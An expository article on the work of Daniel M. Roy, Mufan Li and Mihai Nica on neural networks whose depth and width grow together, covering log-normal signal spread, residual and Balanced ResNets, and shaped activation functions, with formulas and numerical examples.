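# Daniel M. Roy, Mufan Li and Mihai Nica on the limits of very deep and very wide neural networks

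## Why depth and width are taken to infinity together

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Its width, $n$, is the number of neurons in each hidden layer, and its depth, $d$, is the number of hidden layers. Theorists often describe large networks by letting their size go to infinity, because averages then converge and formulas get simpler. They have usually sent the width to infinity and held the depth fixed. Between 2021 and 2023, Daniel M. Roy, Mufan Li and Mihai Nica worked out what changes when depth and width grow together in networks at initialization, before training, when all the weights are drawn at random.

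Roy is a statistician at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, Li earned a doctorate at Toronto with Roy as an advisor, and Nica is a probabilist at the University of Guelph. Li, Nica and Roy wrote *The Future is Log-Gaussian* (2021) and *The Neural Covariance SDE* (2022). Li and Roy wrote the third paper, *The Shaped Transformer* (2023), with Lorenzo Noci, Chuning Li, Bobby He, Thomas Hofmann and Chris Maddison.

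### The network before training

The simplest case is a fully connected network, where every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function, the activation function, to every entry. A common choice is ReLU, $\varphi(z)=\max(z,0)$, which keeps positive entries and sets negative ones to zero. For an input $x$ with $n_{\text{in}}$ entries,

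$$z_1=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}}W_0x,\qquad \varphi_\ell=\varphi(z_\ell),\qquad z_{\ell+1}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\,W_\ell\,\varphi_\ell ,$$

and a last matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, with the same factor $\sqrt{2/n}$, turns $\varphi_d$ into the output. At initialization every entry of every matrix is an independent Gaussian draw with mean 0 and variance 1. The 2 is there because ReLU throws away half of the squared length on average, and the factor puts it back. (Practitioners know this choice as He initialization.)

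The behavior of an untrained network matters because training starts from it. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step along the derivative of the error with respect to that weight, and by the chain rule this derivative contains a product with one matrix per layer. Long products of matrices tend to grow or shrink exponentially. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a simple example: multiply a vector $d$ times by the same symmetric matrix and its length behaves like $\lambda^d$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the largest eigenvalue. Huge gradients are numerically unstable (the exploding gradient problem), and tiny ones stall learning (the vanishing gradient problem). Boris Hanin and Nica, in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), expect these problems to be worst at the start of training, before the weights have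 picked up any structure from the data.

### What infinite width gives, and where it fails

If the depth stays fixed while the width grows, the input to each neuron is a sum of more and more random terms, so it becomes Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Radford Neal showed this in 1994 for a single hidden layer, and Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017) extended it to any fixed number of layers in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*. In the limit, the outputs for any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Each layer's covariance is a fixed function of the previous layer's, so it is the same for every draw of the weights.

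Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, carried the limit into training. For a network with a single output $f$ and parameters $\theta_p$, the neural tangent kernel is

$$K(x,x')=\sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_p}.$$

To first order, the kernel $K$ gives how much a gradient step on the example $x'$ changes the output at $x$. In a finite network, $K$ is random at initialization and changes as the weights change. At infinite width, it converges to a fixed function and stays there throughout training, so the network trains like a linear model with features fixed in advance. If the kernel is positive definite and the loss is convex in the outputs, gradient descent moves toward a global minimum. But the features cannot adapt to the data.

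Whether that reduces accuracy seems to depend on the experiment. Lee and colleagues compared Gaussian-process predictions with trained finite networks on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the Gaussian processes typically did better. But Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, point to finite networks that often beat the tangent kernel's predictions when trained with large initial learning rates.

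The clearer problem is depth. Each layer in effect averages over $n$ neurons, and an average of $n$ random terms has an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ relative to its expected value. This hardly matters for ten very wide layers, but over $d$ layers the independent errors accumulate to about $\sqrt d\cdot 1/\sqrt n=\sqrt{d/n}$. If $d$ grows in proportion to $n$, this total does not vanish as the network grows. The proportional limit therefore takes $d$ and $n$ to infinity together, with $d/n$ tending to a positive constant $T$. A network with 100 layers of 100 neurons and one with 1,000 layers of 1,000 neurons both have $T=1$, so the same limit approximates both.

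### One input, layer by layer

The effect already appears for a single input in one number per layer, the scaled squared length $q_\ell=\frac{2}{n}|\varphi_\ell|^2$ of the hidden vector. We scale the input so that the starting value $q_0=|x|^2/n_{\text{in}}$ is 1.

A Gaussian matrix applied to a vector of length one produces $n$ independent standard Gaussian numbers $g_1,\dots,g_n$, whichever way the vector points. ReLU also commutes with positive scaling: doubling its input doubles its output. So the length of the old hidden vector comes out as a factor, and

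$$q_{\ell+1}=q_\ell\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n 2\varphi(g_i)^2 .$$

Now look at a single term $2\varphi(g)^2$. Half of the draws are negative and contribute nothing, so its mean is $2\cdot\tfrac12\cdot 1=1$. Its mean square is $4\cdot\tfrac12\cdot 3=6$, since the fourth moment of a standard Gaussian is 3. Its variance is therefore $6-1=5$, and the average of $n$ such terms has mean 1 and variance $5/n$. In other words

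$$q_{\ell+1}=q_\ell\left(1+\frac{R_\ell}{\sqrt n}\right),\qquad \mathbb E[R_\ell]=0,\quad \operatorname{Var}(R_\ell)=5,$$

with independent $R_\ell$ in different layers. The infinite-width argument replaces the bracket by 1, which is fine for any fixed number of layers and wrong for a number proportional to $n$.

Logarithms turn the product of brackets into a sum. Since $\ln(1+u)\approx u-u^2/2$, each layer adds to $\ln q$ a random amount with mean about $-5/(2n)$ and variance about $5/n$. After $d$ layers the means add up to $-5d/(2n)$ and the variances to $5d/n$, the central limit theorem makes the sum Gaussian, and

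$$q_d\;\longrightarrow\;\exp\big(\mathcal N(-\tfrac52T,\;5T)\big).$$

A positive quantity is log-normal, or log-Gaussian, if its logarithm is Gaussian. The minus sign comes from compounding, even though the average multiplier is exactly 1. For example, a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 0.99 of the original value.

*The Neural Covariance SDE* contains a second derivation, by a method that extends to harder cases. It starts from Brownian motion, a continuous random path $B_t$ with $B_0=0$ whose movements over separate stretches of time are independent, and whose movement over a stretch of length $s$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $s$. A stochastic differential equation (SDE),

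$$dX_t=b(X_t)\,dt+\sigma(X_t)\,dB_t,$$

describes a quantity that moves in each instant by a steady part, the drift $b$, and a random part, the diffusion, of strength $\sigma$. Li and Nica (2023), in *Differential Equation Scaling Limits of Shaped and Unshaped Neural Networks*, suggest reading such an equation as the limit of many small steps:

$$Y_{\ell+1}=Y_\ell+\frac{b(Y_\ell)}{n}+\frac{\sigma(Y_\ell)\,\xi_\ell}{\sqrt n},$$

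where the $\xi_\ell$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Over $n$ steps the drift terms, each of size $1/n$, add up to something of order 1. The random terms are much larger, but they partly cancel, and they also add up to order 1. Layer $\ell$ corresponds to time $t=\ell/n$, and the network ends at time $T$.

The squared length fits this pattern with zero drift and $\sigma(q)=\sqrt5\,q$. Its limit is geometric Brownian motion, $dX_t=\sqrt5\,X_t\,dB_t$, which has the solution $X_t=X_0\exp(\sqrt5\,B_t-\tfrac52t)$. At $t=T$ this is the log-normal formula again.

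### A hundred layers and ten layers

When $n=d=100$, so that $T=1$, the mean of $q_d$ over random initializations is still 1, as in the infinite-width limit, but the median is $e^{-2.5}$, about 0.08. Only about 13% of networks have $q_d$ above 1, and they contribute about 87% of the mean. For the middle 95% of networks, $q_d$ ranges from roughly 0.001 to 6.6, whereas in the infinite-width limit it is 1 for every network.

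With the same width and ten layers, $T=0.1$. The median is 0.78, about 36% of networks end above 1, and the middle 95% lie between 0.2 and 3.1. Infinite width approximates the typical network tolerably well here, but the spread is not negligible for a network ten times as wide as it is deep.

These figures come from the limit formula, so they are approximate for a width of 100. The mean of $q_d^2$ gives a check on the approximation, since it is exactly $(1+5/n)^d$. For $n=d=100$ that is about 131, compared with $e^5\approx148$ in the limit and 1 under infinite-width theory. The gap between 131 and 148 is modest for a quantity so sensitive to rare large values.

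Rescaling the weights does not help much. Increasing their variance by about 2.5% in each layer would bring the median for $n=d=100$ back to 1, but it would also raise the mean to about 12 and leave the spread of the logarithm unchanged. He initialization corrects the average size of the signal, while the ratio $d/n$ controls how far a particular network deviates from that average.

Given the last hidden layer, each output is Gaussian with variance $q_d$, so over random initializations it is a Gaussian variable times the square root of a log-normal variable. All outputs of the same network share that square root, so if one is unusually large, the others probably are too. In the infinite-width limit, by contrast, the outputs are independent.

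### The first results of this kind

The proportional limit for neural networks goes back to Hanin and Nica's 2018 paper, and the one-input formula above is a special case of their theorem. They allow layers of different widths $n_1,\dots,n_d$, and they let each neuron be active with probability $p$, independently of the rest. The logarithm of the scaled squared length is then approximately Gaussian with mean $-\beta/2$ and variance $\beta$, where, up to a small correction from the first layer,

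$$\beta=\Big(\frac3p-1\Big)\sum_{i=1}^d\frac1{n_i}.$$

ReLU corresponds to $p=\tfrac12$, which gives the 5. A linear network, with no activation function, has $p=1$ and gives 2. The weights can follow any symmetric distribution, Gaussian or not, with the right variance, finite moments and no single value of positive probability. The distribution's shape affects only the first-layer correction. Because the sum is over the reciprocals of the layer widths, one narrow layer can add as much to it as many wide ones.

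Hanin and Nica also prove that the matrix of derivatives of a ReLU network's output with respect to its input stretches a fixed vector by a random amount with the same distribution as in their matrix product. Gradients therefore have the same log-normal spread. Hanin had already proved in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?* (2018) that the variance of the gradients grows exponentially in the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths.

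The Gaussian with variance $\beta$ in Hanin and Nica's theorem appears only when the depth $d$ and the width $n$ go to infinity together. If the width goes to infinity first, the logarithm of the squared length goes to 0 at every depth. If the depth goes to infinity first while the width stays fixed, the logarithm in a linear network with Gaussian weights falls without bound, at a steady rate per layer.

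Their 2019 paper asks what becomes of the tangent kernel. For a ReLU network at initialization, the mean of $K(x,x)^2$ divided by the square of the mean of $K(x,x)$ is of order $e^{5d/n}$, up to constant factors. So in the proportional limit the kernel stays random. It also moves. After one gradient step on the single example $x$, with squared error, the average change in $K(x,x)$ per unit of learning rate, relative to its mean, is of order

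$$\frac{d^2}{n\,n_{\text{in}}}\,e^{5d/n}.$$

If the input dimension, depth and width are all comparable, the first training step changes the kernel by an amount of the same order as the kernel itself. At fixed depth, the change shrinks like $1/n$ as the width $n$ grows.

The theorem covers only one input and the first step, and Hanin and Nica write only that the kernel "may learn data-dependent features". Later papers, including Li and Nica's, make the stronger claim that it shows networks learn features in the proportional limit. Hanin and Nica add that fully connected ReLU networks train stably only when $d/n$ is fairly small, and they conjecture a useful middle range in which the ratio is small enough for stability but large enough for the kernel to change.

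The depth at which the Gaussian approximation fails depends on the architecture. Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, studied linear recurrent networks, which apply the same random matrix at every step instead of a new one. In these networks the errors reinforce each other, and infinite-width predictions for the average size of the signal fail after on the order of $\sqrt n$ steps, where $n$ is the width. For a width of 10,000, that is on the order of a hundred steps, compared with a critical depth on the order of 10,000 layers for a feedforward network.

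General guarantees are much weaker. Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, proves that the Gaussian limit still holds for a broad class of activation functions and weight distributions if the depth grows no faster than $(\log_2 n)^{1/3}$, which is still below 3 when the width $n$ is one million. For a ReLU network with Gaussian weights and a single input, Celli's bound on the distance from the Gaussian limit is of order $d/n$, which is consistent with the log-normal formula. Celli writes that much less is known about the case of more than one input.

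The calculation for one input relied on each layer having an independent multiplier. Most very deep networks in use have skip connections, which copy part of the signal past each layer, so the layers are no longer independent.

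## Residual networks and their log-Gaussian output

Each layer of a residual network (ResNet) adds a newly computed signal to a copy of the signal it receives. In their 2021 paper, Li and colleagues worked out how this changes the log-normal formula for a single input. Their network is

$$z_0=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}}W_0x,\qquad z_\ell=\lambda z_{\ell-1}+\gamma\sqrt{\frac2n}\,W_\ell\,\varphi(z_{\ell-1}),\qquad z_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}W_{\text{out}}z_d ,$$

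where $\varphi$ is ReLU and all the weights are again independent standard Gaussian draws. The skip weight $\lambda$ multiplies the copy and the residual weight $\gamma$ multiplies the new signal. (The paper writes $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ for them.) With $\lambda=0$ and $\gamma=1$ there is no copy, and the network is fully connected in the old sense.

The new signal points in a random direction, so in a wide network it is nearly perpendicular to the old one, and the squared lengths add. Each layer therefore multiplies the squared length by roughly $\lambda^2+\gamma^2$. Setting $\lambda=\gamma=1/\sqrt2$ keeps this factor at 1.

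### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of the paper begins with a formula that is exact at every width and depth:

$$z_{\text{out}}\;\overset{d}{=}\;\frac{|x|}{\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}}\,(\lambda^2+\gamma^2)^{d/2}\,e^{G/2}\,\vec Z .$$

The symbol $\overset{d}{=}$ means that both sides have the same distribution. The vector $\vec Z$ has independent standard Gaussian entries, and $G$ is a single random number, independent of $\vec Z$. In the infinite-width limit $G$ is zero, leaving only the Gaussian vector.

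The theorem then describes $G$ in the proportional limit. It becomes Gaussian, with

$$\mathbb E[G]\approx-\frac\beta2+2c\,h_{\text{total}},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(G)\approx\beta+c^2I_{\text{total}},$$

$$\beta=\frac2n+\frac dn\cdot\frac{5\gamma^4+4\lambda^2\gamma^2}{(\lambda^2+\gamma^2)^2},\qquad c=\frac{\gamma^2}{\lambda^2+\gamma^2},$$

up to errors of order $d/n^2$. The corrections $h_{\text{total}}$ and $I_{\text{total}}$ come from the skip connections and are zero in a fully connected network.

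To see where $\beta$ comes from, suppose $\lambda^2+\gamma^2=1$ and let $u_\ell=z_\ell/|z_\ell|$ be the direction of the hidden vector. Write $a_\ell=2|\varphi(u_\ell)|^2$, which is twice the share of the squared length that sits in positive entries. As in the one-input calculation for fully connected networks, the matrix $W_{\ell+1}$ produces a Gaussian vector $g$ whichever way its input points. So

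$$\frac{|z_{\ell+1}|^2}{|z_\ell|^2}\;\overset{d}{=}\;\lambda^2+\gamma^2a_\ell\,\frac{|g|^2}{n}+2\lambda\gamma\sqrt{\frac{a_\ell}{n}}\;g_1 ,$$

where $g_1$ is the component of $g$ along the old vector. Multiplying these ratios over all layers gives $|z_d|^2/|z_0|^2$, because everything in between cancels, and its logarithm is again a sum over layers.

If $u_\ell$ were uniformly distributed over all directions, $a_\ell$ would have mean 1 and variance about $3/n$. The length term $|g|^2/n$ has variance $2/n$. Together these contribute $5\gamma^4/n$, and the overlap with the old vector adds $4\lambda^2\gamma^2/n$. The sum of these contributions over $d$ layers is the main part of $\beta$. The first matrix adds a small extra $2/n$.

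The directions are uniform and independent from layer to layer in a fully connected network, but they are neither in a residual network, since $u_{\ell+1}$ contains part of $u_\ell$. The dependence fades exponentially with the distance between layers, however, so the sum is still Gaussian by a version of the central limit theorem for weakly dependent terms.

### Hypoactivation and interlayer covariance

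One would expect half of the ReLU neurons to be active, by symmetry. Li and colleagues found slightly fewer, and call this hypoactivation. They measure it by

$$h_\ell=\mathbb E\,|\varphi(u_\ell)|^2-\tfrac12,\qquad h_{\text{total}}=\sum_{\ell=1}^d h_\ell .$$

The direction $u_\ell$ takes a random walk on a sphere from layer to layer. The strength of the new signal is proportional to $|\varphi(u_\ell)|$, and so is the size of the step. When the positive entries account for little of the length, the next step is short and the walk stays nearby for longer. Averaged over layers, the positive entries therefore account for a little less than half of the length. The effect is small because, for almost every direction in a high-dimensional space, the length is split nearly evenly between positive and negative entries.

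For $\lambda=\gamma=1/\sqrt2$, simulations give $h_{\text{total}}\approx-0.876\,d/n$. In a network of width 100, the positive entries hold about 49.1% of the squared length. This shortfall from half has little effect in one layer, but over 100 layers it lowers the mean of $G$ by about 0.876.

The other correction is the interlayer covariance. If an unusually large share of the length is in positive entries at one layer, the same is probably true at the next, because the skip connection carries much of the vector forward. The fluctuations then reinforce each other instead of averaging out. The angle $\theta_k$ between directions $k$ layers apart satisfies $\cos\theta_k\approx(\lambda/\sqrt{\lambda^2+\gamma^2})^k$, and the covariances add up to

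$$I_{\text{total}}\approx\frac1n\sum_{\ell\neq\ell'}\kappa(\theta_{|\ell-\ell'|}),\qquad \kappa(\theta)=\frac{6\sin\theta\cos\theta+(\pi-2\theta)(1+2\cos^2\theta)}{\pi}.$$

The function $\kappa$ falls from 3 for identical directions to 0 for perpendicular ones.

### The unproved step

All of this assumes that $u_\ell$ is close enough to uniform for the approximations to hold, which the paper does not prove but states as Conjecture 5. Under this conjecture, the mean and variance of $|\varphi(u_\ell)|^2$ match their values for a uniform direction up to a relative error of order $1/n$, and the covariance between two layers matches the formula above equally well. The error bound has to be the same for all layers, however deep the network.

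The walk of directions looks like a Brownian motion on the sphere that slows down in some places. This comparison is hard to make rigorous because $n$ sets both the dimension of the sphere and the size of the steps. The conjecture appears to still be open.

Simulations support it fairly directly. At a depth of 200 and over a range of widths, Li and colleagues compared the mean, the variance and the covariances between layers one and two apart with their predicted values, and found errors of the expected size. In networks with 50 layers of 50 neurons, hypoactivation starts at zero and quickly settles at a steady level, which supports using one bound for all layers. When they tested the conclusion itself with $d/n=1$, the error in the predicted variance of $G$ shrank like $1/n$, as expected from the theorem, and the error in the mean shrank faster. So there is little reason to doubt the formula,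 but for ordinary ResNets it remains a conditional result.

### Balanced ResNets

Li and colleagues also propose a change to the architecture that removes both corrections, which they call a Balanced ResNet. Before training, they toss a fair coin for every neuron to decide whether it applies $\max(z,0)$ or $\max(-z,0)$. Training does not alter this choice.

For any fixed hidden vector, the active neurons now account for exactly half of the squared length on average over the coin tosses. Neighboring layers still have similar directions, but separate coin tosses decide which of their neurons are active, so the covariance between layers is exactly zero. Theorem 4 then gives $\mathbb E[G]\approx-\beta/2$ and $\operatorname{Var}(G)\approx\beta$, and its proof does not need the conjecture.

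An example with $\lambda=\gamma=1/\sqrt2$ and $d/n=1$ shows how much difference this makes. Here $c=\tfrac12$ and, leaving out the $2/n$, $\beta=\tfrac54+\tfrac44=2.25$. Summing $\kappa$ over all pairs of layers gives $I_{\text{total}}\approx12.8$, which adds $12.8/4=3.2$ to the variance of $G$ in an ordinary ResNet, for a total of about 5.4. This agrees with the paper's rounded figures, where the variance of a squared output contains a factor of about $e^{5.5}$ for ordinary ResNets and $e^{2.5}$ for Balanced ones.

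The table applies the limit formulas to $e^G$, the factor by which the variance of a network's outputs differs from its infinite-width value.

| Network with $d/n=1$ | Variance of $G$ | Median of $e^G$ | Mean of $e^G$ | Middle 95% of $e^G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 5 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.001 to 6.6 |
| Ordinary ResNet | 5.4 | 0.14 | 2.1 | 0.001 to 13 |
| Balanced ResNet | 2.25 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.02 to 6.1 |
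| Infinite-width limit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At these weights, skip connections alone do not reduce the spread. The smaller $\beta$ would by itself more than halve it, but the interlayer covariance cancels that reduction. The mean also increases with $d/n$, even though $\lambda^2+\gamma^2=1$.

All outputs of a network share the factor $e^{G/2}$, and the correlation between the squares of two of them is

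$$\frac{e^{\sigma^2}-1}{3e^{\sigma^2}-1},\qquad \sigma^2=\operatorname{Var}(G),$$

which rises from 0 toward $\tfrac13$ as $d/n$ grows. For an ordinary ResNet with equal weights it is already about 0.17 at $d/n=0.1$.

Like rescaling the weights, dividing all the activations by a common constant does not reduce the spread. If the output for one input is a thousand times larger than for another, it stays a thousand times larger. Li and colleagues expect large outliers to skew batch normalization, which rescales activations using their statistics over a batch of inputs. They also expect the gradients with respect to the weights to have a similar spread, though their proof concerns the derivative of the output with respect to the input, in Balanced ResNets.

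Did the lower spread help with training? They ran a few small tests on CIFAR-10, and the convolutional networks reached these test accuracies:

| Architecture | Ordinary | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 95.09% | 95.08% |
| ResNet101 | 94.93% | 94.70% |

The Balanced ResNet101 was slightly ahead early in training and finished 0.2 points behind. Fully connected ResNets with 30 layers of 1,000 neurons also performed about the same in both versions on MNIST and CIFAR-10. So the random signs did not improve performance, though they did little or no harm.

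However, these networks are much wider than they are deep. For the fully connected ones, $d/n=0.03$, and by the formulas the variance of $G$ is about 0.16 for the ordinary version and 0.07 for the Balanced one, so there was hardly any spread for balancing to remove. The experiments don't include networks with depth comparable to width, where Balanced ResNets might help.

### A residual weight that shrinks with depth

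So far $\gamma$ has stayed fixed as the network gets deeper. Hayou and Yang (2023), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks*, instead set $\lambda=1$ and multiply the new signal by $1/\sqrt d$. Their layer has no factor 2 under the root, so in the notation used here $\gamma^2=1/(2d)$. The squared length then grows on average by a factor of $(1+\frac1{2d})^d$ over the whole network, which is 1.61 for five layers and never exceeds $\sqrt e\approx1.65$. If the factor on the new signal shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt d$, the signal explodes. If it shrinks faster, the random layers no longer have an effect, and the covariance between inputs stays as it was at the start.

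With this choice, each neuron's value converges to the same Gaussian, and different neurons become independent, whether the width goes to infinity first, the depth does, or both grow together in any proportion. The distance from the limit is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt d$. Hayou and Yang simulated networks with 500 layers of 500 neurons and found that the last layer's distribution was nearly Gaussian in the residual network and heavy-tailed in a fully connected one.

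The covariance between two inputs also converges to a fixed value, the same for every draw of the weights. Their equation for it implies that the correlation $\rho$ satisfies

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt}=\frac{1}{2\pi}\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}-\rho\arccos\rho\right),\qquad t=\ell/d ,$$

with $t$ running from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. Two inputs at right angles start with $\rho=0$ and end at about 0.14.

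Substituting $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma^2=1/(2d)$ into the formula for the log-normal factor's parameter $\beta$ gives about $4/n$ (with $\gamma^2=1/d$ it would be $6/n$), which vanishes as the width grows, whatever the ratio $d/n$. Each layer now adds a relative error of order $1/\sqrt{dn}$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, so $d$ layers accumulate only about $1/\sqrt n$. The substitution is an illustration and not a proof, since even the more general version of Theorem 1, where the weights vary by layer, requires $\gamma$ to stay above a fixed positive number.

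Li and Nica conclude that the order of the limits matters in networks without skip connections because those networks multiply random matrices. In Hayou and Yang's network, each layer multiplies by a matrix close to the identity.

The two theories don't contradict each other, but they describe quite different networks. Hayou and Yang regard $1/\sqrt d$ as the natural scaling because the output blows up with $\lambda=1$ and a fixed $\gamma$. Li and colleagues avoid this by taking $\lambda^2+\gamma^2=1$, but the copy carried by the skip connections then fades with depth. With $\lambda=\gamma=1/\sqrt2$, the cosine between hidden directions ten layers apart is only about 0.03, so the skip connections have an effect over a few layers and the network as a whole behaves much like a fully connected one. Under the $1/\sqrt d$ scaling, the cosine between the first and last hidden vectors stays near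 0.78 at any depth.

### Training with the smaller residual weight

Hayou and Yang's proof uses the independence of the layers, which is lost after one step of gradient descent because the weights in each layer then depend on those in all the others. Two later papers extend the theory to training. Both scale the output and the learning rate so that the hidden features keep changing even at infinite width.

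Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, study one source of dependence, which arises because backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients, sends them back through the same matrices that carried the signal forward. At initialization, the resulting correlation disappears as the width grows, but after a single training step it no longer does. In a network of $d$ layers, the correlation then contributes a term of order $1/d^2$ per layer, compared with $1/d$ for the main effect of the gradient step, so its total contribution is of order $1/d$ and vanishes as the depth grows.

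This leaves a pair of coupled stochastic differential equations, one for the features and one for the gradients, which Yao and colleagues call neural feature dynamics. They prove that, after any fixed number of training steps, the network's output converges to the output given by these equations. Features can therefore keep changing in a very deep network even if $d/n$ has no positive limit.

The theorem takes the width to infinity first and the depth second, and it assumes that the limiting equations have a solution and that their covariance matrices do not become singular. The activation function must also have a continuous derivative, which excludes ReLU. The same paper includes a test of the mechanism on CIFAR-10 with networks of width 128. One version was trained normally, and the other started with independent random matrices for the backward pass. With the $1/\sqrt d$ scaling, the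 two versions' losses became nearly identical at moderate depth, but without it they remained different.

Zhang and Hayou (2026) study the order of the limits in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*. They drop the activation function, so the network is linear in its input, but its training is still nonlinear in the weights. After any fixed number of gradient steps, the output converges in probability to the same value along every path to infinite depth and width. For one training example with target $y$, learning rate $\eta$ and scaled squared input length $q_0$, the limiting output is 0 before training and $\eta\,y\,q_0\,e$ after the first step.

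Convergence in probability allows rare exceptions, and here they are so large that, at any fixed width, the mean of the squared output after one ordinary gradient step goes to infinity with depth. In a few initializations the signal grows in every layer, which makes the gradient step enormous, and the next forward pass then multiplies $d$ enormous matrices. The probability of such an initialization falls like $e^{-ad^2}$ for some constant $a$, but the squared output rises like $e^{bd^2}$ with a larger constant $b$. Gradient clipping, which caps the total size of each update, removes the problem. With clipping, Zhang and Hayou prove convergence in mean square, with a root-mean-square error of at most a constant times $1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt d$.

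For nonlinear networks, they have only experiments. After ten training steps, the outputs of networks with ReLU or one of four other activation functions approached a common value along five fixed ratios of width to depth. The deepest of these networks had twice as many layers as neurons per layer, and most were wider than deep.

Multiplying the new signal by $1/d$ gives another limit, in which the random signals at initialization average out over the layers and an ordinary differential equation replaces the stochastic one. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, distinguishes the dimension $D$ of the vector that the skip connections carry from the number $M$ of neurons inside each layer. With $D$ fixed, he proves that training converges to a single limit as the depth grows, even if $M$ stays small, so a deep enough ResNet trains as if it were infinitely wide. Chaintron, Chizat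 and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, let $D$ grow as well. In their experiments, the limit changes if $D$ stays in proportion to $Md$, the total number of hidden neurons, so the ratio that matters here is $D/(Md)$ rather than depth to width.

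## Shaped activations and the equation for the covariance between inputs

The log-normal formulas describe the hidden vectors of a single input. With two inputs, the angle between their hidden vectors also matters, and the correlation $\rho$ is the cosine of that angle. As a fully connected ReLU network gets deeper, $\rho$ tends to 1 for every pair of inputs. In the limit, all the hidden vectors point the same way, so the outputs for different inputs differ by at most a scale factor.

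### How the correlation collapses

At infinite width, each layer changes the correlation by a fixed rule:

$$\rho_{\ell+1}=\frac1\pi\left(\sqrt{1-\rho_\ell^2}+\rho_\ell\arccos(-\rho_\ell)\right).$$

Starting from 0.3, $\rho$ is 0.48 after one layer, 0.60 after two and 0.88 after ten. It then approaches 1 more slowly, with $1-\rho$ shrinking roughly like $44/\ell^2$.

Finite networks collapse faster than the rule predicts. Li and colleagues simulated 8,192 networks, each with 150 layers of 150 neurons, starting from $\rho=0.3$, and the final correlations were typically closer to 1 than predicted. The random part of each step gets smaller as $\rho$ approaches 1, so a correlation that happens to get close to 1 tends to stay there.

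Li and Nica later described this difference with a separate stochastic differential equation. They prove that $\ell^2(1-\rho_\ell)$, which levels off near 44 at infinite width, converges to the solution of this equation at depths proportional to the width. The drift is infinitely strong at time zero, which holds the quantity at its infinite-width value there. As depth increases, the drift weakens and the noise makes the quantity vary more from network to network.

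Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021) argue in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* that collapse leads to slow training, poor generalization or both, because distances between outputs no longer reflect distances between inputs. Li and colleagues also connect collapse with exploding gradients.

### Shaping the activation function

Earlier methods tuned the variances of the weights and biases, but this only slows the collapse. Martens and colleagues changed the activation function instead. Their method, Deep Kernel Shaping, shifts and rescales the function's input and output, using four constants fixed before training. They choose the constants so that, at infinite width, the squared length stays at 1 and small errors in it don't grow. Inputs at right angles must also stay at right angles, and the function that takes the input correlation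 to the output correlation must have a modest slope at $\rho=1$, such as 1.5, but not exactly 1, which would make the network linear.

With this change, Martens and colleagues trained residual networks without normalization layers on the image dataset ImageNet about as fast as standard ResNets. They did the same without skip connections when they used K-FAC, an optimizer that accounts for the curvature of the loss. The networks generalized slightly worse than standard ResNets.

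The method does not fully suit ReLU. Doubling the input of a ReLU only doubles its output, so one of the four constants is redundant. Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, therefore used a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a slope $s$ instead of setting them to zero. At infinite width, one layer then changes the correlation by

$$\rho_{\ell+1}-\rho_\ell=\frac{(1-s)^2}{\pi(1+s^2)}\left(\sqrt{1-\rho_\ell^2}-\rho_\ell\arccos\rho_\ell\right).$$

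They pick $s$ so that the whole network maps a correlation of 0 to a chosen target. For a target of 0.5, the formula gives a slope of about 0.79 with 100 layers and 0.93 with 1,000, so the activation function gets closer to a straight line as the network gets deeper. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network of this kind, with no skip connections or normalization layers, nearly matched the validation accuracy of the corresponding ResNet. Unlike with earlier initialization methods, accuracy did not fall with depth.

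Both methods calculate correlations at infinite width, so they leave out the random differences between networks. They also find the activation's shape numerically, so they don't show how it should depend on depth and width when both are large.

### From one layer to a stochastic differential equation

Li and colleagues answered this by following the covariance matrix $V$ through the layers. Its entry for inputs $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is

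$$V_\ell^{\alpha\beta}=\frac cn\,\langle\varphi_\ell^\alpha,\varphi_\ell^\beta\rangle,\qquad c=\frac{1}{\mathbb E[\varphi_s(g)^2]},$$

where $\varphi_s$ is the shaped activation function, $g$ is a standard Gaussian number, and $c$ replaces the 2 of He initialization. Given the hidden vectors of one layer, each neuron in the next receives jointly Gaussian values for the different inputs, with covariance $V_\ell$, and the neurons are independent. The distribution of $V_{\ell+1}$ therefore depends on the earlier layers only through $V_\ell$, which makes $V$ a Markov chain. Given the last $V$, the outputs are Gaussian too.

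This chain has no SDE limit for an ordinary ReLU, because the jump from 0.3 to 0.48 does not shrink as the width grows. Li and colleagues therefore let the two slopes of the activation function depend on the width:

$$\varphi_s(x)=s_+\max(x,0)+s_-\min(x,0),\qquad s_\pm=1+\frac{c_\pm}{\sqrt n}.$$

With $c_+=0$, $c_-=-1$ and $n=100$, this is a leaky ReLU with slope 0.9.

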